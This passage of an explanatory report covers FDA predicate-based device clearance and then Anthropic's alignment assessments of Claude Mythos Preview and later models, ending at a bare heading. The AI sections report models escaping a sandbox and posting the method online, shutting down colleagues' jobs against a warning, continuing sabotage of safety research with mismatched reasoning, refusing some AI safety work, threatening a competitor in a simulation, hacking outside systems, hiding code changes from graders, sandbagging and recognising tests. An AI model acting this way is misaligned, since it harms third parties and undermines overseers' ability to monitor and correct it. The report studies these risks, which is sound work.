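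Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of devices cleared through the 510(k) process, and 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recalls. Premarket approval handles the most dangerous products, so these figures don't make the 510(k) a better test, but they do show that direct evidence before sale leaves many problems undiscovered. RAPS reports that Maryam Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval and found that most features of the devices and their trials were not significantly associated with later recalls. They concluded that monitoring after sale is essential.

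### What the FDA is changing

In September 2023 the FDA proposed guidance on choosing better predicates. As MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices* explains, it would encourage makers to pick predicates that the FDA had cleared on the basis of well-established methods, and to consider their recall history. A companion draft, FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification*, describes four situations that may call for clinical data:

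- The new device has different indications for use.
- Its technology is different.
- Laboratory and other non-clinical tests cannot establish equivalence.
- The predicate turns out to have a new or greater risk.

These drafts address several weaknesses in the chains, but such guidance is not binding. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed both as "under construction", along with guidance on evidence for implants. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the priorities for fiscal 2027 include AI and surgical robots.

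An earlier reform lets makers of certain devices meet performance criteria instead of comparing the device directly with a predicate, so a fixed standard replaces a moving baseline. Citeline's *It's Raining Guidance Docs* describes this as an expansion of the existing "abbreviated" 510(k). In Citeline's *A No-Predicate 510(k) Future*, Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, predicted that this route would become the "pathway of choice" for many companies. That has not happened for AI, where only 2 of the 159 devices cleared through the 510(k) process in 2024 used any kind of abbreviated submission.

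AI makers can also ask the FDA to approve specified future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Almarie and colleagues found such plans in 28 of the 168 summaries from 2024. A plan that set minimum performance for every update would provide a fixed baseline, but comparing each update only with the previous one would allow performance to drift.

Some software now needs no clearance. Mondaq's *A Busy Day In The (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that guidance from January 2026 broadened the interpretation of the exemption for programs that support doctors' decisions.

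Generative AI is harder to fit into the 510(k) process, because its possible inputs and outputs are too varied to test exhaustively. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 that suggests borrowing from how hospitals assess doctors. Developers would test a system's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm the results under realistic clinical conditions. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, including repeated tests and clinicians' review of sample outputs. This would require much better data on harm after sale than the Institute of Medicine found in 2011.

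## Claude Mythos Preview: the best-aligned model so far, with a higher risk

AI developers also compare each new product with its predecessor. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released. On the same day it rated the model's risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison was mainly with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, and Anthropic staff used the model widely.

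### What the risk rating covers

The rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) and covers the risk that an AI system working inside an organisation will misuse its access on its own initiative, for example by skewing the results of safety research or leaving a hidden weakness in code for a later model to exploit. It does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic concentrates on actions that could make a later disaster much more likely, for example by raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50 percent.

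Anthropic separately assessed how likely the model is to attempt such an action and how likely an attempt is to get past monitoring and security. It rated the overall risk in words rather than as a number, so outsiders cannot work out how much higher the risk is than for Opus 4.6.

Greater capability is one reason for the higher rating. Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at software engineering and cybersecurity, which also makes it better at getting around restrictions. People also give it longer tasks with less supervision. Anthropic had improved its monitoring and its alignment tests since Opus 4.6 but still concluded that the risk had risen.

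Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. For instance, it checks simulated tasks before training to make sure they do not reward cheating, but it missed some faulty ones and the model trained on them. Another error unintentionally gave the model an incentive that affected its written reasoning, the step-by-step text it produces before it acts. Monitors read that text for signs of trouble, so training that shapes it could make it less revealing. Anthropic did not think these errors created significant danger at this level of capability, but said the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

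### Scores compared with Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of more than 200 pages on the model's abilities and safety tests, says that Mythos Preview is, by "essentially all available measures", the best-aligned model the company has trained. The table shows some of the report's results, including several where the new model did worse.

| What the test measured | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
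|---|---|---|
| Refused malicious requests while working as a coding agent | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Completed harmless or dual-use coding requests | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Responded appropriately throughout long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 64% | 94% |
| Followed an attacker's hidden instructions while operating a computer (one attempt) | 17.8% | 0.4% |
| Same attack, with 200 attempts for each goal | 78.6% | 21.4% |
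| Treated requests from opposing political sides alike | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| Refused political requests | 4.0% | 13.5% |
| Refused, usually in part, to help with AI safety research | 12% | 18% |
| Continued to sabotage safety research after testers supplied a transcript in which the sabotage had begun | 3% | 7% |

Opus 4.6 failed to refuse about 17% of malicious coding requests, and Mythos Preview about 3%. The new model completed almost as much permitted work as the old one, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. Successful attacks fell even more, by a factor of about 40 for a single attempt, though an attacker with 200 attempts still achieved about one goal in five. These attack figures are for models that reason at length and run without extra safeguards.

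Other tests had little room for improvement. On a set of difficult harmful requests, Mythos Preview gave harmless responses 99.14 percent of the time, compared with 99.19 percent for Opus 4.6, a difference within the margin of error.

External testers ran the sabotage test, and the 7 percent is for the later of two unreleased versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier version continued in 12 percent of cases. In 65 percent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning did not match its actions, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers this a narrow weakness, because the testers had to write the beginning of the sabotage themselves. The testers found no sabotage when they gave the model research tasks without such a beginning.

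Calling one model "best-aligned" therefore means deciding how much each test matters. Most people would probably accept a few more refusals of political questions in return for much better resistance to attackers. A laboratory that plans to hand its safety research to the model might care more about the last two rows of the table.

### How fewer lapses can cause more harm

Anthropic compares the model to a mountain guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs in more dangerous places, and the danger can outweigh the extra care.

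An invented example shows how large the effect can be. The expected number of severe events is:

*severe events = actions × rate of misbehaviour × share of misbehaviour that is severe*

Suppose the old model takes 10 million consequential actions in a year. It misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000, and 1 in 1,000 of those cases is severe:

*10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1*

The new model misbehaves half as often, but people use it five times as much, and its misbehaviour is three times as likely to be severe:

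*50,000,000 × 1/20,000 × 3/1,000 = 7.5*

Heavier use accounts for most of the increase from 1 severe event to 7.5, but the chance of a severe event per action is also one and a half times as high with the new model. A customer who uses the new model only as much as the old one therefore still faces a higher risk.

To bring the total back to one severe event, the developer would have to cut misbehaviour to 1 in 150,000 actions, a fifteenth of the old rate. It could instead add external checks that stop about 87 percent of the severe cases, or restrict who uses the model and for what.

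Anthropic has not published figures for these quantities, but its evidence suggests that all three moved in the same directions as in the example. Misbehaviour became less frequent. In simulated tasks that tempted the model to do damage, Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3 percent of the time, less than any earlier model tested. Use became broader and less supervised. The potential for severe harm also grew. Opus 4.6 turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably in a test that left out some of the browser's defences.

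Early versions of Mythos Preview also caused a few dozen significant incidents inside Anthropic. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox, a computer environment with restricted access, and send a message to the researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being told to. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job. It shut down all similar jobs, including other people's, despite a specific warning to be careful.

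These versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the rise in incidents mainly to broader use and partly to slightly worse behaviour in some early versions. It changed the training several times in response. It has not seen equally severe misbehaviour from the final model, although that model still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

### What a better score means

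The lower rate of misbehaviour is an estimate from tests, also called evals. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company says that a model is "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI tests, recommends deciding first whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a test can measure directly, such as how often a model refuses a particular set of requests. A construct is an abstract quality, such as alignment, that people must infer from such measurements. The 96.7 percent refusal rate is strong evidence about malicious coding requests but much weaker evidence about alignment in general.

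Much of Anthropic's evidence about alignment comes from an automated audit. One AI model, the investigator, receives a short description of a scenario and plays the part of users, software tools or other AI systems to provoke the model under test. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen qualities, such as deception, flattery and reckless use of tools. Anthropic ran about 2,300 of these sessions for each model. Half used a version of Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge, and half used Mythos Preview. The models ranked the same either way, and Anthropic found no sign that either judge favoured itself.

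A poorly chosen measure can reward the wrong behaviour. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, describes the company's example of a model that refuses to discuss suicide. It would score well on a test that counts refusals but fail people in a crisis. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring refusals of harmless requests alongside compliance with harmful ones. It also recommends testing long conversations, because people often extract dangerous information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may handle the fifth badly.

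Scores can also improve because developers train towards the tests, even without copying any questions. Suppose a developer tries 20 changes to a model's training, none of which has any real effect, and keeps the version with the highest score. That score will typically be nearly two standard errors above the version's true level by chance alone, which looks like a convincing improvement. A fresh set of tests would show that the model hadn't improved.

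Anthropic takes some precautions against this. Its alignment tests, apart from the review of behaviour during training, use different tools, prompts and detailed scenarios from the training. It also keeps many audit scenarios private to keep them out of later models' training data. But it runs the audit regularly during training, and it changed the training of Mythos Preview with the observed incidents in mind. Some of the audit scenarios continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had misbehaved. Anthropic acknowledges that a new model with equally serious faults in different situations would look better than it should on these scenarios, though it doubts that this had much effect on its results.

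Averages can also hide rare, severe failures. If one of the 2,300 sessions scored 10 for deception instead of 1, the average would rise by only 0.004 points. Even 2,300 sessions without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 770, whereas Anthropic's monitoring of real coding sessions found early versions clearly covering up their actions in fewer than one in a million. The audit partly makes up for this by using situations that tempt a model to misbehave, but somebody has to think of them.

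Before Anthropic's staff could use the first version of Mythos Preview as an agent, a team tested it for 24 hours and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. It tended to occur in long sessions on computers with network access, which the automated investigator cannot easily imitate.

Evaluation awareness makes the scores even harder to interpret. In about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model considered that it might be in a test, often without writing this down. For a later model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that such awareness appeared to influence a specific choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three slightly older models. The 29 and 43 percent figures measure different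 things, so they do not show a trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, nobody can correct the scores for it.

### Mixed results in later models

Comparisons between later models are less one-sided than the one between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) reports both gains and losses for these models on its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety tests.

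| New model and predecessor | Where the new model did better | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 | Seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour; political even-handedness (97.9% against 86.2%) | More willing to say something it believes false under pressure; slightly more wrong answers to factual questions |
| Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 | Warmer and less presumptuous in long conversations about eating disorders | Fewer harmless replies to single risky requests about eating (95.6% against 96.9%); more likely to judge a user's body in a photograph |
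| Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Refused more harmful coding requests (84.3% against 66.6%); attackers with 15 attempts succeeded far less often (7.1% against 83.2%) | No clear loss in the main results |

Haiku 5.5 outperforms its predecessor by more than small flaws in the tests could explain. The two Opus models differ by only about one percentage point on eating disorders, and that gap shrinks to within the margin of error when the model runs on Anthropic's website with the company's standing instructions.

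Those instructions can reverse a ranking. Anthropic tested how often the Sonnet models acknowledge opposing political views. Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than Sonnet 5 without added instructions (41.4 against 45.7 percent), but more often with the website's instructions (60.2 against 52.9 percent). On this measure, the new model is therefore better for visitors to the website but worse for a business that builds its own product on the model without added instructions.

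Anthropic also cautions that its scores for misleading behaviour are most useful for comparing models with each other, because the judge scores every session, including those where the behaviour was unlikely to arise. Suppose only one session in 20 gives a model a reason to lie. A model that lies whenever it has a reason would get the worst score of 10 in those sessions and the best score of 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.45. A model that lies half as often would average about 1.2. The averages rank the two models correctly, but both are so close to 1 that both models look honest.

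Some tests combine a model's willingness and ability to cause harm in one number. In one test, Anthropic instructed models to secretly carry out a harmful task while doing an ordinary job. When the monitor couldn't see their reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 percent. Haiku 5.5 often declined to try, which suggests better alignment, but the monitor also caught most of its attempts, which suggests lower ability. A later Haiku that was just as reluctant but more skilful would succeed more often.

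Overall results have not improved with every release. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had a rate of misaligned behaviour comparable to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, with increases in some areas. It placed Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, "slightly behind Mythos Preview" on behaviour but ahead of most earlier Claude models. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", although many individual scores continued to improve.

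### Whether each generation is more aligned

Jan Leike of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI argue that models are becoming more aligned with each generation. Setbacks in individual releases do not refute a trend over several years, and the comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 supports that trend. Attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often, and deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. Anthropic attributes the gains partly to changes in training and partly to the more capable model's better judgment. If that is right, capability can help alignment, since a model that understands a request better is less likely to do damage by misreading it.

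Critics answer that a more capable model would score better whether or not it was more aligned. *Claude Mythos*, a newsletter post by thezvi, includes comments by several of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, compares the model to a brilliant candidate in imperial China's civil service examinations, who would write outstanding essays on Confucian ethics. The essays would show that the candidate knew what the examiners wanted, but not whether the candidate was virtuous. Yudkowsky would accept that Mythos Preview set new records on alignment tests, but not that it is the most aligned model.

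Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that developers remove the faults they can see. Anthropic noticed early versions scheming to get around obstacles, changed the training until the behaviour largely disappeared, and then announced its best-aligned model. Soares regards the early behaviour as a warning about the model's underlying aims, which retraining may have hidden instead of corrected. Drake Thomas, who worked on the system card at Anthropic, replied that it states fairly clearly that such methods would be inadequate for a superintelligent system. Soares welcomed the card's bluntness but thought it treated the incidents more as rare lapses than as signs of deep misalignment.

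If retraining only hid the faults, they should persist in situations that developers tested less. The sabotage result is some evidence of this, and so is a test by the company Andon Labs. It had an earlier version of Mythos Preview run a simulated vending-machine business against older Claude models, and Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than they were. For example, it made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. However, every model was instructed to maximise its profits relative to the others or face shutdown, and Andon Labs did not test the final version.

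Other evidence suggests the improvement is real. Mythos Preview did better on many tests that don't resemble its training. Anthropic also used Petri, an open-source audit, to compare models from several developers, with models from three companies as judges. An early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on Petri's safety measures. Anthropic's monitoring of coding sessions found no clear case of the final model covering up its actions. This evidence doesn't show what a model would do if it could recognise every test and evade every monitor, which is the situation that most concerns Yudkowsky and Soares.

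Another reply is that current models are still misaligned in ordinary work, regardless of the trend. The most common complaint from Anthropic's staff about the final Mythos Preview was that it continued with tasks when it should have stopped and waited for a person. Researchers gave a later model, Sonnet 5.5, records of sessions in which an AI model had hidden changes to code from an automated grader, and asked it to summarise the work as its own. It left out the hidden changes about 4 percent of the time. This was one of the best results of any Claude model, which is consistent with Leike and Barak's claim about improvement. But a company that lets a model change its software unsupervised still has to decide whether 4 percent is acceptable, even though older models did worse.

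The newsletter's writer accepts Anthropic's judgment of Mythos Preview for now, but with less confidence than the company and with growing doubt about later models. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is similarly unsure whether current assessment techniques alone could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model a year from now. Anthropic itself warned in the system card that, without further progress, its methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems.

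## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: judging a new model by earlier ones

Anthropic judges a new model both by testing it and by looking at the record of earlier models. The continuity argument is that the new model probably has no dangerous hidden goals, because Anthropic built it in much the same way as earlier models and nobody found such goals in them. The earlier models therefore serve as evidence about the new model as well as a baseline for comparison.

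Anthropic worries most about coherent misaligned goals. A model with such a goal would pursue it in many situations and try to hide it. For example, it might slightly misreport the results of many safety experiments until Anthropic came to trust a safeguard that the model could later exploit.

### The argument step by step

1. Anthropic trained its earlier models in similar ways to the new one, and they were not much less capable.
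2. Those models could not have hidden serious misalignment for long, because many people used them, sometimes for important work, and researchers were looking for signs of trouble.
3. Nobody saw such signs.
4. The earlier models therefore probably had no serious misalignment, and Anthropic's way of training models probably does not produce it.
5. The new model is therefore unlikely to have it.

People reason like this every day. If thousands of customers have eaten a bakery's bread without falling ill, the next loaf is probably safe. The inference fails if the baker has changed the recipe, or if the bread causes an illness that takes decades to appear.

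### From the 2025 pilot to Mythos Preview

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4 and set out the conditions under which the conclusions would also cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. To let the analysis apply to later models, Anthropic left out most of what it had learned from Opus 4 after release.

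The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the continuity argument in full. It covers Opus 4.6, which differed only moderately from Opus 4.5. Anthropic thought the differences were too small to have changed the model's alignment dramatically, and expected that it would have caught a less dramatic change in alignment. It estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers were looking for serious misalignment in its released models at any given time.

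Anthropic also said that this was "not a fully general form of argument". It cannot show in advance that all future models are safe. It can fail even for two very similar models if someone has secretly tampered with the newer one's training data. It can also fail if a misaligned model does nothing noticeable for months to avoid getting caught. Anthropic considered such caution very unlikely in models of that time, because it expected to see less careful failures first.

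Experiments with deliberately misaligned models provided some support. Anthropic's researchers had used heavy-handed training to give one model a hidden objective, but the model readily confessed this objective until they gave it more training not to. Small changes to the normal training process did not easily produce subtle or coherent misalignment.

By April, both kinds of evidence had become weaker. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview as riskier than its predecessors. The model was also a larger advance on Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been on the models before them, so Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight. It was also less confident in the experiments, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than the models in them. Anthropic still counted the record as some evidence, because it saw enough continuity in the parts of development that matter most for alignment. It redacted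 some details to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders cannot fully check how similar the training was.

### When a clean record is strong evidence

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief, shows how much a clean record should count. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent belief that a company's training process is flawed, meaning that it produces seriously misaligned models. Let *D* be the probability that people would have noticed by now if it did. A sound process always leaves a clean record (the example ignores false alarms), while a flawed one leaves a clean record with probability 1 − *D*. After a clean record, the belief becomes:

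*P(flawed | clean record) = 0.1 × (1 − D) / [0.1 × (1 − D) + 0.9]*

A clean record lowers the probability of a flawed process from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent if *D* is 95 percent, but only to 9.1 percent if *D* is 10 percent.

There is more doubt about the new model, because something important in its training or abilities may have changed. In the table, the chance that the earlier record applies to the new model is either 90 or 50 percent. If it does not, the chance that the new model is misaligned goes back to 10 percent.

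| Chance that people would have noticed (*D*) | Process is flawed, after a clean record | New model is misaligned, if the record applies with 90% probability | New model is misaligned, if the record applies with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9.5% |

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *D*. But the last column shows why Anthropic was right to give the argument less weight for Mythos Preview. If a large jump in capability leaves only a 50 percent chance that the old record applies, the risk is about 5 percent even if past detection was nearly certain.

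A clean record also changes which kind of misalignment is most likely to remain. Suppose the original 10 percent consists of 8 percent for clumsy misalignment, which people would notice 95 percent of the time, and 2 percent for patient misalignment, which is more dangerous and which they would notice 5 percent of the time. After a clean record, the total falls to about 2.5 percent, but patient misalignment accounts for more than four-fifths of it.

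The continuity argument is strongest when earlier models were bad at concealment. Opus 4.5 was not subtle enough to avoid detection in tests designed to provoke scheming, which makes its clean record more informative. But later models will be judged against newer predecessors, and a more capable predecessor may be better at hiding, which would make its clean record less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

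### What Anthropic claimed in August

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, as they stood on July 15. The continuity argument is Claim 3.1 in the report's larger case. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through that case claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* and welcomes Anthropic's definitions. Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of what a model computes in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. Anthropic does not count honest mistakes as misalignment.

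Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds:

| Kind | Meaning | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has reason to think it exists | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown and pervasive | It affects behaviour across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing | A severe form is very unlikely; if one existed, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe |
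| Unknown and context-dependent | It appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss | Expected harm is low (with less confidence), and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |

For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk down into three factors:

*risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented*

The continuity argument concerns the probability of unknown pervasive misalignment. It is stronger for this than for context-dependent misalignment, because frequent misbehaviour gives people many chances to notice. If people have a 1 percent chance of noticing each incident, they have a 99.3 percent chance of noticing at least one of 500 incidents, but less than a 10 percent chance of noticing at least one of 10. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, and more incidents do not help if one blind spot hides them all.

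Anthropic gives three further reasons to doubt that its models have severe pervasive misalignment. It has experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models, it has examined the training of the new models, and it has tested their alignment. Like the continuity argument, each reason alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from all four together that it is "very unlikely".

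Combining different kinds of evidence in this way is reasonable if they would not all fail for the same reason. But several of them depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself says many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

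Suppose a misaligned model without covert capabilities has a one in five chance of getting past each of four independent checks. Its chance of getting past all four is 1 in 625. If one misaligned model in ten has strong covert capabilities and always gets past all four, about 10 percent of misaligned models go undetected, more than 60 times as many as if none had those capabilities. A fifth check of the same type would hardly reduce that 10 percent.

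Claim 7 is that Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company, is sufficient. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7. Anthropic wrote the list and then argued against each item, so its success with those eight shows little about how it would handle a danger it had not thought of.

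The continuity argument also requires a small gap between the new model and its predecessors, and Anthropic finds that gap harder to measure than before. It describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's own research, it solved 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register increases in capability.

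### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic thought its claims probably still supported a rating of "very low" for misalignment. It chose "low" because it had become less certain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz points out that the rating could hardly have been lower, since Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in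 August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents, and a separate one in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in earlier models. The incidents are not evidence of a hidden long-term goal.

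The incidents count more heavily against the premise that people would have noticed. The fourth, a break-in involving an early version of Opus 4.6, took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it for seven months. In February, Anthropic reported that it had detected no incident that could conceivably involve a seriously misaligned goal. Mowshowitz asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice something worse. One fair reply is that pervasive misalignment would leave far more traces than four incidents. But these models were not trying to stay hidden, so *D* should be lower for a model that was.

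### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness also lowers *D*, because a misaligned model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. It might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

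Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. In Opus 4.6, for example, it found a moderate effect, mainly on the model's willingness to go along with misuse. Mowshowitz objects that the effect would be much larger in a dangerously misaligned model. The objection matters because *D* is the chance of noticing misalignment *if it exists*. An aligned model has little reason to change its behaviour when it recognises a test, so a small effect in aligned models is weak evidence of how a misaligned one would behave.

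An experiment in the August report supports Mowshowitz's point. Researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores from automatic graders, by cheating if necessary. The trained model cheated more than the original on a set of coding tests. When the researchers presented the tests as a check for cheating, the trained model cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the test called for honest behaviour. The original model's rate of cheating did not change significantly. Revealing the purpose of the tests therefore partly concealed the trained model's fault.

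Anthropic can check its test results against how its models behave in real use. If its training tended to produce models that behave well only when tested, the company would expect their behavior to differ between tests and at least some real use. In February it reported no major differences of this kind in its past models. For example, both before and after release, Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that merely returned the answers needed to pass a test.

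That check is useful but incomplete. A model that waits for a rare opportunity would behave the same in tests as in nearly all real use. Anthropic's alignment tests can also miss ordinary faults. A business simulation not meant to test alignment revealed mildly worrying behaviour in Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had not expected from its alignment tests.

Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to distinguish pervasive from context-dependent misalignment. Mowshowitz points out that a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Such a model could misbehave throughout its real work and still look well behaved in every test. He thinks context-dependent misalignment may be as dangerous as the pervasive kind, or more so.

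### What METR accepted and what it could not publish

METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Opus 4.6, METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, although METR wanted more analysis in places.

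METR was more critical of another part of the February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates research and development as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating. The rating may still have been right, but readers could not rely on the published argument for it.

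For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but not whether Anthropic had left anything out. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

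METR had much more access when it examined the August section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's own contribution.

The public cannot see all the evidence behind this judgment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that redactions in a companion report removed some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic said the withheld evidence was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their research. Critics also question METR's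 independence, because it needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access. METR's agreement is still stronger evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but readers have to take part of it on trust.

### Whether warning signs would come first

Anthropic lists four main limitations of its August case. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, evaluation awareness may be more common, and context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find. The fourth is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A sudden change would especially weaken the continuity argument, because the last model before the change could have an excellent record.

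Mowshowitz expects such tipping points because a model that understands the consequences of getting caught has no reason to try a scheme until the scheme is likely to work. The model may therefore be able to deceive well before it does so. If he is right, the early failures that Anthropic counts on as a warning might never appear.

There is some evidence for Anthropic's more optimistic expectation. Its models fail in visible and clumsy ways, as the hacking incidents and the cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview show, and those failures came from attempts to finish a task. Mowshowitz agrees that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the current models, and that people would probably know about it. But he found the supporting arguments weaker than he had expected, so reading them made him slightly less confident that the risk is low, and he leans towards a rating of "medium".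 He particularly doubts that safeguards would stop a pervasively misaligned model, since it would already have escaped detection.

Faster progress would make the argument harder to support. METR estimates that Anthropic's AI development is now very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. If Anthropic releases models more often, people have less time to find faults in each one before the next one replaces it, and if it keeps the same schedule, each model differs more from the last.

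A developer can compensate by introducing a model gradually. Anthropic now reviews its most capable models before its own staff use them widely, and it first used Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. This gives it some direct experience with a new model before relying on it more heavily. But the review has to be short, and most or all of its evidence comes from versions of the model saved during training. Anthropic therefore has to assume continuity even between a partly trained model and the finished one.

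## The European test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

Anthropic decides for itself how much the record of earlier models should count in favour of a new one. In the European Union, a code of practice sets formal conditions for such a comparison. A developer that shows that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed can skip some checks, including testing by outside experts.

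### The law behind the test

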